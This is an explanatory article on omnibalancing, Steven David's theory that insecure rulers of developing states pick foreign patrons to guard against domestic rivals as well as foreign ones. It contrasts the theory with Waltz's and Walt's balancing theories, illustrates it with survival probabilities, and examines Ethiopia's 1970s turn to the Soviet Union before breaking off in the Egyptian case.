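# Omnibalancing and why insecure rulers seek foreign protection against domestic rivals

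## Why do states ally, according to the standard theories?

Omnibalancing is a theory in international relations about how the rulers of weak states choose their foreign partners. Steven David, an American political scientist, set it out in the journal World Politics (1991), arguing that such rulers seek help against every threat to their hold on power, at home as well as abroad. David meant it to correct older accounts of why states ally.

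Suppose a ruler fears the country's own army more than any neighbour. The nearest neighbour is strong and the two countries have an old border dispute, but many people expect a coup and nobody expects an invasion this year. Two distant powers offer help. One would sign a defence treaty and sell tanks and aircraft. The other, which is on friendly terms with the neighbour, would train a palace guard, pass on warnings of plots and lend enough money to pay the officers. Someone who knew only the standard theories would expect the ruler to choose the treaty and the weapons, because the neighbour is the only danger those theories consider.

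Either offer would create an *alignment*, a pattern of security cooperation between states, with or without a treaty. An *alliance* is an alignment that the partners have written into a formal agreement. The strong state that supplies protection or resources is the *patron*, and the weaker government that receives them is the *client*.

### Balancing against power

The standard theories belong to the realist school and start from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands over states. A country under attack has no police to call, so it must defend itself or find allies. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known form in the 1970s, assumed that states are the main actors in this system and that their main goal is to survive, which means guarding their sovereignty. John Mearsheimer restates both assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*. Waltz deduced from these assumptions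 that states will watch the distribution of power closely and try to stay somewhat stronger than their likely rivals.

When one state grows too strong, another can *balance* by arming itself or allying with others against the strong state. Or it can *bandwagon* by siding with the strong state, perhaps to escape attack or to share the winnings. Waltz expected states to balance. Stephen Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) quotes Waltz's argument that lesser states with a free choice go to the weaker side, since "it is the stronger side that threatens them". Waltz added that the weaker side also values them more, but his argument applies only if the coalition is strong enough to deter an attacker. Where no possible coalition would be, states have much less reason to join one.

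If states mostly balance, a would-be conqueror meets more resistance with each success. Waltz's phrase for this, quoted in Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, is "success leads to failure". If states mostly bandwagon, each conquest brings in new followers, so empires are easy to build but also brittle, because a small setback can set off a wave of defections.

American officials in the Cold War tended to believe that states bandwagon. Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), cites a 1953 National Security Council paper which warned that allies unsure of American strength or will would be tempted to become neutral. He attributes the long war in Vietnam partly to the same fear that allies would defect if the United States withdrew. Walt thought this fear was exaggerated because he found balancing to be far more common than bandwagoning, and he concluded that the United States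 could worry less about looking weak.

*Chain gangs and passed bucks* points out that Waltz's theory explains patterns in the international system, such as the recurrence of war and the repeated formation of balances, while many of the people who borrow it want to know what a particular government will do next. A balance may form even though several states hung back and left the balancing to others, which Christensen and Snyder call passing the buck. A defender of Waltz can therefore fairly say that the theory was never meant to predict which patron a frightened ruler would pick, but this leaves the ruler's choice unexplained.

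### Balancing against threat

Walt objected that if states balance against power, the strongest state should face the rest, and the big conflicts of the twentieth century do not fit that well. *Testing theories of alliance formation* gives the figures. Before Russia left the First World War, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. After Russia left and the United States joined, the share held by Germany and Austria's opponents reached 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the American side attracted the richer set of allies. By the 1980s the American coalition led the Soviet one by more than 3 to 1 in national product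 and nearly 2 to 1 in population.

The wars are the weaker half of this evidence. A coalition needs enough strength to stop its enemy, and one that ends up with far more than enough may only have been careful, or lucky in its late arrivals. The Cold War numbers are harder to explain away, because there the strongest single state in the world was also the one that others chose to join. (A version of the puzzle came back after 1991, when no coalition formed against the United States.)

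Walt's answer was that states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. He named four things that make a state threatening:

- **Power.** A state with more people, industry and soldiers can do more harm, other things being equal.
- **Proximity.** Nearby states are more dangerous than distant ones, since armies and fleets lose strength over distance.
- **Offensive capability.** Some forces can seize a neighbour's territory, and others are good mainly for holding one's own.
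- **Perceived intentions.** Of two equally strong states, the one that looks more aggressive will drive others into alliance against it.

By this logic, Western European governments allied with the United States during the Cold War because the Soviet Union, though the weaker superpower, threatened them more. It had a large land army, they suspected it of wanting more territory, and it was close, while the United States was an ocean away.

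That explanation relies heavily on intentions, which are hard to measure. Observers often infer what a government feared from the allies it chose, and a theory that then uses the fear to explain the choice is circular. Walt conceded that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure but replied that a balance of power is too, which is true but does not fully answer the objection. Doubts about these theories as a group have since grown. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, judged that realists might at most rescue a "weak" form of balance of power theory and would probably do better with a broader account of how states compete for power.

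Walt tested balance of threat theory outside Europe, on cases that bear directly on weak states. Walt's book examines alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 in detail, and the later article covers Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In the book, Walt found that neither foreign aid nor political penetration (influencing a country's politics from inside, through agents, advisers and propaganda) is by itself a powerful cause of alignment. This finding matters for omnibalancing because it implies that a ruler who chooses patrons for money and personal protection should be an exception.

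### The state as a single actor

Waltz and Walt disagree about what states balance against, but both assume that the state is a single actor that arms and allies against dangers from beyond its borders. Mohammed Ayoob (1991), in *The Security Problematic of the Third World*, found the same assumption in most Western writing on security, along with a second, that the threats are mainly military and require a military response. As an example, Ayoob cites the journalist Walter Lippmann, who defined a nation as secure if it can avoid war without giving up its core values, or can keep them by winning a war. This definition does not cover coups or rebellions.

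During the Cold War, "Third World" was the usual name for the poorer and mostly once-colonised countries outside the two blocs. David used it for every country except the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, China and the European states. Most writers now prefer "developing states".

Walt's four tests of threat can be applied to the army in the opening example. It is the most powerful organisation in the country, its barracks are a short drive from the palace, it has the means to attack, and the ruler fears its intentions. By Walt's own measures, the army may well be the most threatening force the ruler faces, and his theory excludes it only because it is not a state.

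Walt's Iranian case has the same feature. In 1946 Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after British and American forces had left, and breakaway governments held power in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation, negotiating with both governments in June and bringing three members of the communist Tudeh Party into the cabinet in August. But on 17 October the shah ordered Qavam to remove the Tudeh ministers, and the next day he asked the Americans for support yet again. The United States announced a modest arms sale on 28 October, and the Iranian government went ahead with its plans to retake Azerbaijan.

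Walt sees this as balancing against a threatening neighbour, and as all the more striking because Iran did it without a firm American guarantee. That seems right but incomplete, because the shah and Qavam actually moved against other Iranians, the rebels in the north and the communists in the cabinet. The foreign and domestic threats were so entangled that we cannot tell from this case which of them drove the search for American help. An alliance that strengthens a country against its neighbours can also weaken the ruler who signs it. When Iran later wanted to join the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed treaty network, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed it because he thought membership would endanger the shah's position at home.

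*Regime security* is the safety of those who govern, as distinct from the safety of the country. The distinction rarely matters for foreign policy in a settled democracy, where leaders who lose office return to private life and the country's defences stay as they were. But a ruler who falls to a coup may lose liberty or life even when no foreign state threatens the country. Job (1992), in *The Insecurity Dilemma*, describes state authorities who define national security as the security of their own regime and so set it against the demands of ethnic, social and religious groups among their own people.

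The distinction also changes how one interprets a government that responds too weakly, or not at all, to a dangerous foreign power. Political scientists call this *underbalancing*, and Schweller's later book, *Unanswered Threats* (2006), examines the political constraints that produce it. A ruler might, for example, keep the best regiments in the capital to watch the other regiments, and leave the frontier thinly held. This would look like underbalancing to a general studying the map, but the ruler might consider it prudent.

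### Why weak states strained the theory

These problems matter for the standard theories because such rulers were common in the decades after 1945. Ayoob's article offers one explanation for why they were.

The states of Western Europe look solid because they had centuries to develop, and most of their would-be competitors disappeared along the way. Ayoob quotes the historian Joseph Strayer, who estimated that European states took four to five centuries to mend their administrative weaknesses and win real loyalty from their people. The process was bloody, since central governments had to subdue thousands of local authorities and most of the population resisted. The new states of Asia and Africa had three or four decades to do the same. They had to develop central control, a common national culture, mass politics and the redistribution of wealth all at once, whereas Europe had done so more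 or less one after another. They also started with weak institutions, often inside borders that colonial powers had drawn for their own convenience.

Governments in that position command little loyalty, and many people under them doubt their right to rule. Ayoob traces coups, secessions and rebellions to this weakness, and argues that the insecurity of developing states therefore arises largely within their own borders. He cites a study he edited with Chai-Anan Samudavanija, which found that most of the Southeast Asian leaders it covered were preoccupied with internal threats to their states and regimes. He accepts that foreign threats exist, but argues that they often become serious because of conflicts at home, which can also spread to neighbours with similar troubles. In a later book, *The Third World Security Predicament* (1995), he argued that the early stage of state making explains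 more than theories built on economic development or dependency do.

Latin America is hard for Ayoob to explain because its states had been independent for more than a century before decolonisation got under way in Asia, yet their governments still relied heavily on soldiers to keep order. He answers that the region inherited a political and economic culture from preindustrial Spain and Portugal that held its states back, and that a century is short by European standards. He may be right, but the first point adds a second cause, so his explanation no longer depends on time alone.

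Alliances also worked differently for these states. In Europe, each state's security was tied to that of its bloc. Elsewhere, Ayoob saw many "floating" states, open to whichever great power could help or harm them most, and alliances that were often short-lived, as with Egypt and Somalia. Pakistan lost its eastern half in 1971 despite having aligned itself with the United States.

David counted at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed attempts in the Third World from 1945 to the middle of 1985, or nearly nine a year, and thought the true number might be much higher. About half of the recorded attempts succeeded, but the real success rate was probably lower because failed plots are easier to hide. These figures suggest that a ruler could have had good reason to fear his own army more than a foreign attack, but showing that this fear decided anyone's choice of ally would take separate evidence.

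David found that outside involvement played a significant part in supporting at least 24 of these coups and attempts, and in efforts to suppress 14. Together these make up a little over a tenth of the total, so by this count most coups had no significant foreign involvement. But the 14 are relevant to the ruler choosing between the two offers, because a defence treaty against the neighbour would not ordinarily provide help in putting down a coup.

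## How does omnibalancing say a threatened ruler chooses an ally?

David developed the theory in an article, *Explaining Third World Alignment*, and a book published the same year, *Choosing Sides*. He kept the basic premise of balance of power theory, that actors resist threats. But while Waltz and Walt focus on threats to the state, David focuses on threats to the ruler, which include a colonel plotting against him as well as a neighbouring state's army.

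Realists had a reason for leaving domestic rivals out of their account of balancing. Hans Morgenthau, the most influential realist before Waltz, held that balancing inside a country was fundamentally different from balancing between states, because a country has a government to keep order among its factions. David answered that many Third World governments are themselves factions. According to Selján's (2020) summary of the argument in *The Balance of Power System of the Middle East*, such a government often represents only the group that holds the capital. David also cited Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg, who had argued that in Africa order was more common between states than within them.

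The theory applies when rulers are weak and lack legitimacy, and when the stakes of domestic politics are very high, often including the ruler's life. *Sources of Inter-State Alignments* (Miller, 2002) takes these two conditions from David's article. In most of these countries, as Selján notes, one person or a narrow elite also makes foreign policy, so little prevents the ruler from choosing the country's alignment out of private fear.

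### From ranking threats to picking a patron

A threatened ruler first has to rank all threats together, including coup plotters, rebels, separatists, hostile neighbours and unfriendly superpowers, by how likely each is to end the ruler's time in office. David expected domestic enemies to rank highest more often than foreign ones in the Third World, but the theory does not require this. A ruler whose worst enemy is a neighbouring state should balance against that state, much as Walt would predict.

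The ruler then appeases the secondary, less dangerous adversaries to concentrate on the primary one. A weak government cannot guard the frontier, fight a rebellion and watch its own officers at once, so a concession to a neighbour may free a brigade for use in the capital. According to *Omnibalancing for all* (Stutheit, 2024), the theory applies only when the leader faces an internal threat, the state faces an external one, and there are too few resources to deal with both.

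A ruler may also appease a foreign enemy because it is supplying the domestic one. *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes a passage from *Choosing Sides* in which David expects rulers to side with a superpower that threatens them in order to counter the more dangerous enemies it backs. If a superpower is arming the rebels, an agreement with it could weaken them with less effort than a military campaign.

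Finally, the ruler picks as patron the outside power "most likely to do whatever necessary to keep them in power", a criterion Miller quotes from David's *Choosing Sides*. The patron's overall strength matters less than whether it can and will help the ruler stay in power. A ruler could therefore choose a middling power that would send troops to the palace over a superpower that would defend the border but stay neutral in a coup.

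Other political scientists were developing similar ideas at about the same time. Deborah Larson, whose argument *Bandwagoning for Profit* summarises, proposed that siding with a great power can help a weak regime by ending subversion from abroad, undermining rivals at home and bringing in economic aid. The regime may also look harder to beat when its patron is winning. Jack Levy and Michael Barnett put more weight on resources, arguing that Third World leaders form alliances to get money and arms they need for domestic as well as foreign purposes.

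### Bandwagoning abroad, balancing at home

David argued that a ruler who appeases a foreign adversary in order to defeat a more dangerous enemy at home is balancing. The policy looks like bandwagoning only if the analysis leaves out domestic threats. His two cases were Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union and Egypt's turn to the United States in the 1970s. He argued that neither was bandwagoning, because neither ruler had appeased the primary threat.

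A government that has bandwagoned should stay with the stronger power as long as it fears that power. A ruler who is balancing against domestic rivals should lose interest in the alliance once the danger at home passes or another patron offers better protection against it, even if the foreign power is as strong as ever. A patron who mistakes such a ruler for a bandwagoner will probably put too much effort into looking threatening.

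The ruler's choice may also be bad for the country. David wrote that leaders may protect themselves "at the expense of promoting the long-term security of the state" and of its people's welfare. In *Internal Threat Alliances*, a dissertation that David supervised, Quirk (2014) expects the ruler to keep putting personal and political survival first while the alliance lasts. To predict how the client will fight a rebellion, a patron should therefore ask what would benefit the client's leaders rather than the nation.

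### An example with numbers

David's argument is verbal. The numbers here are an illustration and not his, and they concern the ruler from the opening example, who fears a coup and has offers from two distant powers. Let *d* be the risk that domestic enemies remove the ruler over the next few years, and *f* the risk that a foreign state does. If the two risks are independent, meaning that neither event makes the other more or less likely, the ruler's chance of staying in power is

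(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

Suppose that the domestic risk, *d*, starts at 0.30 and the foreign risk, *f*, at 0.05. The power offering a defence treaty would cut *f* to 0.01 but would not make a coup less likely, so *d* would stay at 0.30. The power offering to train a palace guard would halve *d* to 0.15, but it is friendly with the neighbour, and relying on it would weaken the frontier and double *f* to 0.10.

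| Partner | *d* | *f* | Chance of staying in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67 |
| Treaty | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69 |
| Palace guard | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 |

Under Walt's theory, the ruler would compare only the foreign risks and choose the treaty. Under Waltz's, the ruler would also choose the treaty, but only if the neighbour is the stronger side. Under omnibalancing, the ruler weighs the domestic risks too and chooses the palace guard.

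On these numbers, no defence treaty could be a better choice for the ruler than the palace guard. Even a treaty that cut the foreign risk to zero would leave the ruler at 0.70, because all of the domestic risk would remain. The guard would still be the better choice if it raised the foreign risk to 0.18, more than three times its starting level. But choosing the guard harms the country, since the table shows that the risk of a foreign state overthrowing its government is ten times higher with the guard than with the treaty.

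The treaty becomes the better choice when the ruler is safe enough at home. If the guard always halves the domestic risk and everything else stays the same, the two offers are equally good when *d* is one in six, and the treaty is better when *d* is lower. A ruler with a domestic risk of 0.02 would have a 0.97 chance of surviving with the treaty and 0.89 with the guard. Omnibalancing and Walt's theory both predict that such a ruler will choose the treaty, which is one reason why the behaviour of secure governments is weak evidence for either theory over the other.

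### Gause and the enemy who can reach inside

David's theory doesn't explain how a ruler who mostly fears domestic opponents decides which foreign states to worry about. In his article *Balancing What?* (2003), F. Gregory Gause, an American political scientist who studies the Persian Gulf, argued that rulers most fear the foreign states that can stir up opposition at home, even when another state has a stronger army. In a passage quoted by Hazbun, Gause says that Arab governments have overwhelmingly ranked such threats above those based on "aggregate power, geographic proximity and offensive capabilities". Those are three of Walt's four sources of threat, and the fourth is intentions, so Gause may disagree with Walt less than he appears to.

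Foreign governments can appeal to a ruler's subjects through loyalties that cross borders. In *The International Relations of the Persian Gulf*, Gause lists Arab, Kurdish, Muslim, Sunni, Shia and tribal identities, and describes how ambitious leaders have used them to put pressure on their neighbours. The shah of Iran supported Kurdish opponents of the Iraqi government in the 1960s and early 1970s. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini offered Iran as a model for the entire Muslim world, which worried monarchs whose subjects might be receptive.

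Saudi Arabia supported Iraq in the Iran–Iraq War because it feared that Iran's revolution would spread. If it had been balancing against power, it should have leaned towards Iran, which was in chaos when Iraq attacked in 1980, while Iraq seemed to have the military advantage. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III's scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026) calls Gause's article a compelling explanation of this and other odd-looking choices by Saudi Arabia, Syria and Jordan between 1971 and 1991.

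Gause explains decisions for war in the same way. He argues that Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 largely because he believed outsiders were exploiting divisions in Iraqi society to weaken his regime. A later article, *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War*, examines underbalancing, in this case the failure of Iran's neighbours to combine against it as its power grew. If sectarian loyalty decided alignments, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey should have worked together, since all three are mainly Sunni and Iran is Shia. Gause argues that they did not because their rulers feared for their own security at home.

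Fears of this kind may be exaggerated. The Saudi monarchy outlasted the Arab nationalist campaigns of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and the Gulf monarchies outlasted both the Iranian revolution and Saddam's appeals to their subjects. Their survival does not prove that they had little to fear, because their precautions may have helped. But if a ruler does exaggerate a threat, omnibalancing can correctly predict the ruler's choice even when that choice is a mistake. If the ruler in the example believes that *d* is 0.30 when it is really 0.10, the ruler will take the palace guard and have a true survival chance of about 0.86, where the treaty would have given 0.89.

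Threats to identity and legitimacy do not always come first. *Ideational and Material Forces in Threat Perception*, which compares Syria and Saudi Arabia in the same war, argues that they dominate when the regime's identity is fixed and the government has several ways of keeping the country physically safe. This seems plausible, since a ruler who faces an invading army and has no one to turn to for help will probably worry about the army first.

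### Is every alignment regime protection?

Critics can object that omnibalancing is too easy to apply after the fact. It can explain accepting a superpower's weapons as a way to protect the regime, and refusing them as a way to protect it from nationalist anger. It can even explain an ordinary defence pact, because a ruler whose country falls to an invader will usually lose power too.

Some recent work uses the term broadly. The Fiker Institute (2026) describes the Gulf monarchies as omnibalancing and says strategic hedging (roughly, avoiding too much dependence on any one power) best explains their behaviour. It applies both ideas to their conduct under Iranian strikes since February 2026. Walt would also expect a government attacked by a neighbour to seek help, so calling this omnibalancing adds something only if fear of domestic opponents changed whose help the government sought or what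 it gave in return.

Walt's defenders can argue that his theory already explains the behavior David describes. *Bandwagoning for Profit* points out that Walt expects weak states to bandwagon, and that states with illegitimate leaders and feeble institutions are weak by his measures. It adds that appeasing a lesser enemy to face a greater one fits Walt's general rule that states balance against the most dangerous threat. The first point is a good one, so a weak government siding with a strong power is poor evidence for David. The second works only if a coup counts as a threat, and accepting that concedes more to David than it gains for Walt.

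The best way to answer the charge of hindsight is to make predictions in advance, as Miller did for the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union. The standard theories had trouble there because the weak Baltic states turned firmly away from Russia, while Ukraine, the strongest of the others militarily, moved from an anti-Russian policy to a pro-Russian one. Miller based the predictions on two variables, the internal threats to the leader and the country's economic dependence on Russia. If both were high, the leader should align strongly with Russia, and if only one was high, the leader should align moderately. If both were low, the leader should pursue independence and perhaps oppose Russia. Miller then compared these predictions with the records of Uzbekistan and Ukraine.

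Miller's framework can be tested, since a secure leader with few economic ties to Russia who still aligned strongly with it would count against the framework. But for two of the four combinations of security and economic ties, the framework predicts the same moderately pro-Russian policy, so we cannot tell from that policy alone whether the leader feared rivals or needed Russian gas.

### When the threats are joined

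The formula treats domestic and foreign dangers as independent, but they are often connected, as the Iranian crisis of 1946 showed. More generally, as Selján says of the Middle East, both rulers and insurgents look for outside backers, and foreign governments often help because internal conflicts let them influence who runs the country.

The ruler's choice can reverse if the neighbour is paying the plotters and a defence treaty would scare it into stopping. If the treaty cuts the domestic risk from 0.30 to 0.20 and the foreign risk to 0.01, the ruler's chance of survival becomes 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79, which makes the treaty a better choice than the palace guard. Omnibalancing and Walt's theory would then predict the same partner for different reasons, and an observer could not tell from the alignment alone which reason had moved the ruler.

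Richard Harknett and Jeffrey VanDenBerg widened the theory to deal with interrelated threats. In their account, which Miller adopts, a ruler considers foreign and domestic enemies together and may resist or appease either. For example, leaders in the more democratic post-Soviet states tended to strike deals with powerful groups at home, while the more authoritarian ones tried to crush their opponents. This account describes politics more accurately than a rule that rulers always fight their worst domestic enemy. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because it allows almost any combination of resistance and appeasement unless the analyst can specify in advance which one to expect.

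Quirk raises a different difficulty, based on the American alliances with Colombia (1980–2010) and Afghanistan (2001–2012). In such alliances, the central government may fight insurgents with the patron's help while some of its own police, soldiers or local officials collude with them. The regime is then balancing and bandwagoning at once. If so, treating "the ruler" as a single actor repeats, within the government, the simplification that David objected to in Waltz. The theory should work better for a ruler who controls the security services than for one who controls them only in name, although the second ruler may be in greater danger.

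### Why only developing states?

David limited his theory to the Third World. He thought it reasonable to generalise about so many countries, citing Stephen Krasner's argument that Third World states behaved alike in global negotiations because their governments shared a need for regime security. But he defined the Third World only by listing what it excluded, which explains nothing, and some of the governments he included had been stable for decades. A European ruler who feared a coup would also presumably think about patrons in much the same way as an African one.

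The natural fix is to keep David's conditions but drop the regional limit. Harknett and VanDenBerg named three circumstances that make internal threats likely: people have competing national allegiances, the leadership lacks legitimacy, and the state is the main source of wealth in the society. The third matters because it gives rulers much more to lose if they are removed from office. Miller applied the theory to former Soviet republics, which David's definition had excluded as parts of the Soviet Union, and found that internal threats and economic dependence on Russia explained their alignments better than the older theories did. Stutheit also drops the regional limit and asks how leaders of less developed states respond to a perceived threat from China.

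This revision makes the theory less arbitrary, but legitimacy is hard to measure, particularly where people are afraid to criticise the government. An analyst who can decide afterwards which rulers lacked legitimacy can also choose which cases the theory covers. Miller excludes the Baltic states, arguing that their successful reforms had removed the conditions for internal threats. That may well be right, but it would be more convincing if legitimacy had been measured before those states chose their alignments.

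### Evidence that would count against the theory

The best tests of omnibalancing are cases like the example with two offers. A ruler faces a serious domestic threat and a modest foreign one, the two come from different sources, and each available patron can help with only one of them. If rulers in that position regularly chose the patron who could defend the border, omnibalancing would be wrong about the choices it was meant to explain. A single such choice would not be enough to show this, since rulers misjudge their enemies and patrons sometimes withdraw their offers.

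The timing of realignments also tests the theory. Omnibalancing predicts that rulers will change patrons after an attempted coup, a rebellion or the loss of a patron's help against such threats, even if the foreign balance has stayed the same. If realignments instead followed shifts in neighbours' strength, regardless of trouble at home, that would favour Walt. Evidence that secure and insecure rulers facing similar foreign threats choose the same kinds of partner would also count against omnibalancing.

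David's theory also predicts that an insecure ruler will get something from a patron that is useful against domestic enemies, such as money for the army, guards, intelligence on plots or an end to foreign support for the rebels. If patrons mostly provided air defences and naval visits, it would be hard to argue that fear of a coup had produced these alignments. The theory is about how rulers choose a patron, not whether the choice works, so the fall of a ruler who had chosen one for protection would not refute it.

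All of these tests require evidence of what the ruler feared before choosing, from intelligence reports, private conversations or troop movements. Speeches made afterwards are much less useful, because a ruler who wanted protection from the army has good reason to say the threat came from neighbouring states. Few scholars had done this work on a large scale by 2020. Selján concluded that year that no study had confirmed omnibalancing for the Middle East as a whole, and that only a detailed examination of the region's alignment decisions could do so.

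## Do Ethiopia and Egypt, the original cases, bear the theory out?

David picked Ethiopia and Egypt to illustrate omnibalancing, so they should fit it at least in part. They are still worth checking in detail, because historians have since read thousands of pages of diplomatic records that were secret when he wrote. These records make it possible to put fears, requests and agreements in chronological order, and to work out what a theory that ignored domestic enemies would have predicted at each step.

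### Ethiopia changes sides

In the early 1970s Ethiopia was an American ally under Emperor Haile Selassie. Neighbouring Somalia claimed Ogaden, a largely Somali region in eastern Ethiopia, and had a Soviet base and a Soviet-supplied army, according to The Strategy Bridge's *To the Last Bullet*. On 12 September 1974 a committee of soldiers deposed the emperor. It became known as the Derg, from an Amharic word for "committee". Yordanov's *Soviet involvement in Ethiopia and Somalia, 1947-1991* (2012) reconstructs the Derg's dealings with Moscow from Soviet-bloc and Western archives.

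The officers soon fell out over Eritrea, the Red Sea province whose self-government Haile Selassie had abolished in 1962 and where separatists were at war with the government. General Aman Andom, the first head of state after the emperor and of Eritrean origin himself, wanted a political settlement, but Major Mengistu Haile Mariam wanted a military one and sent troops to arrest him in November 1974. Yordanov writes that Aman killed himself during the shoot-out that followed, while Korn, Samatar and colleagues (1990), in *The Horn of Africa and Arabia*, write that Mengistu and other officers had him killed. Early in 1975 the Derg launched a campaign to crush the Eritreans. Until then, a force of about 25,000 had contained them.

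The Derg needed weapons and was not particular about who sent them. In September 1974 its foreign minister told the British ambassador that arms supply was the only foreign policy question on which the officers had a strong opinion. The officers complained that the Americans had dumped obsolete equipment on Ethiopia and left it weaker than Somalia. The United States had sent several dozen tanks that summer and raised its funding, but the Derg wanted far more and also approached China. In April 1975 a delegation went to Moscow with a modest request and proposed to use Soviet and American weapons side by side. The Soviet ambassador replied in July that help on the scale they wanted might take fifteen years or more of closer relations.

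A state-centred theory explains this part of the case well. Somalia was hostile and had a growing stock of Soviet weapons, so Ethiopia looked for arms. Approaching Moscow also made some sense, since a power that supplied both countries might restrain Somalia. But Waltz and Walt would both have expected Ethiopia to keep its ties with the United States for as long as Moscow was arming Somalia.

On 23 September 1976 Mengistu survived an assassination attempt by the Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Party, a Marxist group that wanted the soldiers to hand power to civilians. In early October he summoned Soviet-bloc representatives and urgently asked for military support. On 11 October the Derg called in the ambassadors of the European socialist states, the first time it had done so on its own initiative. In November Mengistu secretly met the second-ranking official in the Soviet embassy, and they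 discussed a visit to Moscow.

After a shoot-out at the palace on 3 February 1977, Mengistu's side executed his remaining rivals, Derg chairman General Teferi Bante and six other prominent members. Mengistu announced the next day that Ethiopia would seek its arms from socialist countries, and he became chairman a week later. In March, the Soviet Union agreed to supply Ethiopia with 7,000 small arms free of charge.

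The American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told the Senate on 25 February that he had removed Ethiopia from the list of aid recipients because of its human rights record. Even so, in April a committee of senior American officials recommended delivering the non-lethal military aid already on its way and continuing to train Ethiopians. But on 23 April Mengistu ordered several American offices in the country to close. The Pentagon suspended all military supplies four days later, and on 30 April Mengistu ended the two countries' 1953 defence agreement.

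Mengistu left for Moscow on 3 May. Reports put the arms agreement he signed there at $504 million, which brought Soviet pledges over six months to $640 million, more than double what Somalia had received in a decade. Somalia attacked on 23 July and within weeks held most of the Ogaden. Moscow supplied both sides for a time, then stopped sending offensive weapons to Somalia. Somalia's president, Siad Barre, expelled his Soviet advisers in November. A Soviet airlift and Cuban troops then helped Ethiopia drive the Somalis out.

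### Did Somalia cause the turn?

The order of events weakens the Somali explanation but does not rule it out. Somalia's invasion cannot have caused the turn to Moscow, because it came more than two months after the May agreement. Fear of an invasion could have caused it, however. Ethiopian officers had been comparing their army unfavourably with Somalia's since 1974, and in February 1977 Major Birhanu Bayeh, the third-ranking member of the Derg, told a Bulgarian doctor who was also a secret agent that the country's territorial integrity was in danger.

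Mengistu's requests suggest that he was also thinking of enemies at home. His urgent appeal came within weeks of the attempt on his life. Days after the February killings, he asked the Cuban ambassador for small arms for a peasant militia to "safeguard the revolution", and said he expected the Americans to set officials of neighbouring countries against his regime. This is private evidence from before the choice, the kind the theory needs. It is imperfect because Mengistu may have described his enemies in whatever way suited the donor, and the militia could also have been used against Somalis.

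He had some reason to distrust Washington. The American officials who recommended keeping a foothold in April did so in order to be well placed if a friendlier and more humane government came to power. A March memo to the national security adviser singled out the Ethiopian Democratic Union, which was fighting the Derg, as the group closest to American ideas. An army preparing for war with Somalia could have gone on taking American spare parts while it waited for Soviet tanks, much as the Derg had proposed in 1975. A ruler looking for a patron that wanted him to survive had less reason to keep the Americans around. (Yordanov suggests a simpler motive, that Mengistu believed he already had full Soviet backing and could afford the break. The two are compatible.)

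The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Moscow largely controlled it. The Derg asked for Soviet arms seventeen months before anyone tried to kill Mengistu. Soviet officials hesitated because they doubted that the regime would last and did not want to lose Somalia, and Mengistu's victory in February 1977 did much to change their minds. The coup therefore mostly affected Moscow's willingness to become Ethiopia's patron, rather than the Derg's desire for a new one.

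The alignment may also have increased the foreign danger. Arab diplomats said at the time that the first Soviet-bloc deliveries, in March, made it crucial for the Somalis and the Eritreans to win before Mengistu's regime became too strong. If they were right, the search for protection helped cause the invasion that is supposed to explain it. Mengistu would then resemble the ruler in the earlier example who accepts a palace guard and a weaker frontier, although Mengistu may not have foreseen the added danger.

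Eritrea is harder to classify. The war was internal, but the rebels threatened to take away Ethiopia's coast, and a perfectly secure government might have fought to keep it. So the war counts against theories that cover only foreign states, but it doesn't show that Mengistu put himself before the country. Aman, another leader, had wanted to negotiate, and his fate suggests that at least some of the demand for arms came from Mengistu's own choices. Korn and colleagues note that opinion is divided on whether Aman's plan had much chance.

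Fear of rivals seems to better explain why the break with Washington in April 1977 was so complete than why Ethiopia wanted Soviet arms in the first place.

### The end of Soviet support

Korn and colleagues estimate that Soviet weapons worth almost $10 billion reached Ethiopia between 1977 and 1987. The army grew from four divisions to 24, and East Germany helped with internal security. Mengistu could send his forces north once the Somalis had gone, but repeated offensives failed to defeat the Eritreans. Meanwhile, a second rebellion grew in the province of Tigray.

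Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in Moscow in 1985, was much cooler towards Mengistu than Leonid Brezhnev had been. Soviet leaders reportedly said they would honour the arms agreement until it ran out in 1991 but would guarantee nothing after that. Ethiopian armies of roughly 20,000 men each collapsed at Afabet in March 1988 and Ende Selassie in February 1989. In May 1989 officers attempted the first coup since Mengistu had seized power. Mengistu restored relations with Israel that November in the hope of military help, as omnibalancing would predict of a ruler losing a patron. He fled the country in May 1991.

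Yordanov attributes the collapse to Moscow's reluctance to send more aid and to American contacts with Mengistu's opponents. But the two major defeats came while Soviet arms were still arriving, and shipments may have increased after the rebel victories of August and September 1989. Korn and colleagues place more emphasis on forced conscription, purges of the officer corps and the famine of 1984–85. Soviet support had let Mengistu postpone a settlement for more than a decade, and by the time it declined he had little to bargain with.

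### Egypt and the cost of raising an army

Egypt's alignment with Moscow began in the 1950s under Gamal Abdel Nasser. Barnett and Levy (1991), in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments*, study Egypt from 1962 to 1973 and ask why a government facing a foreign enemy seeks an ally when it could raise more troops and money at home.

They argue that raising resources at home is politically risky. New taxes and conscription anger people whose support the ruler needs, and a bigger military budget strengthens the officers who could carry out a coup. An ally that supplies arms on easy credit spares the ruler much of this, though it usually expects some influence in return. The choice therefore depends on the size of the foreign threat, how unstable the government is, and how much military spending the economy can support.

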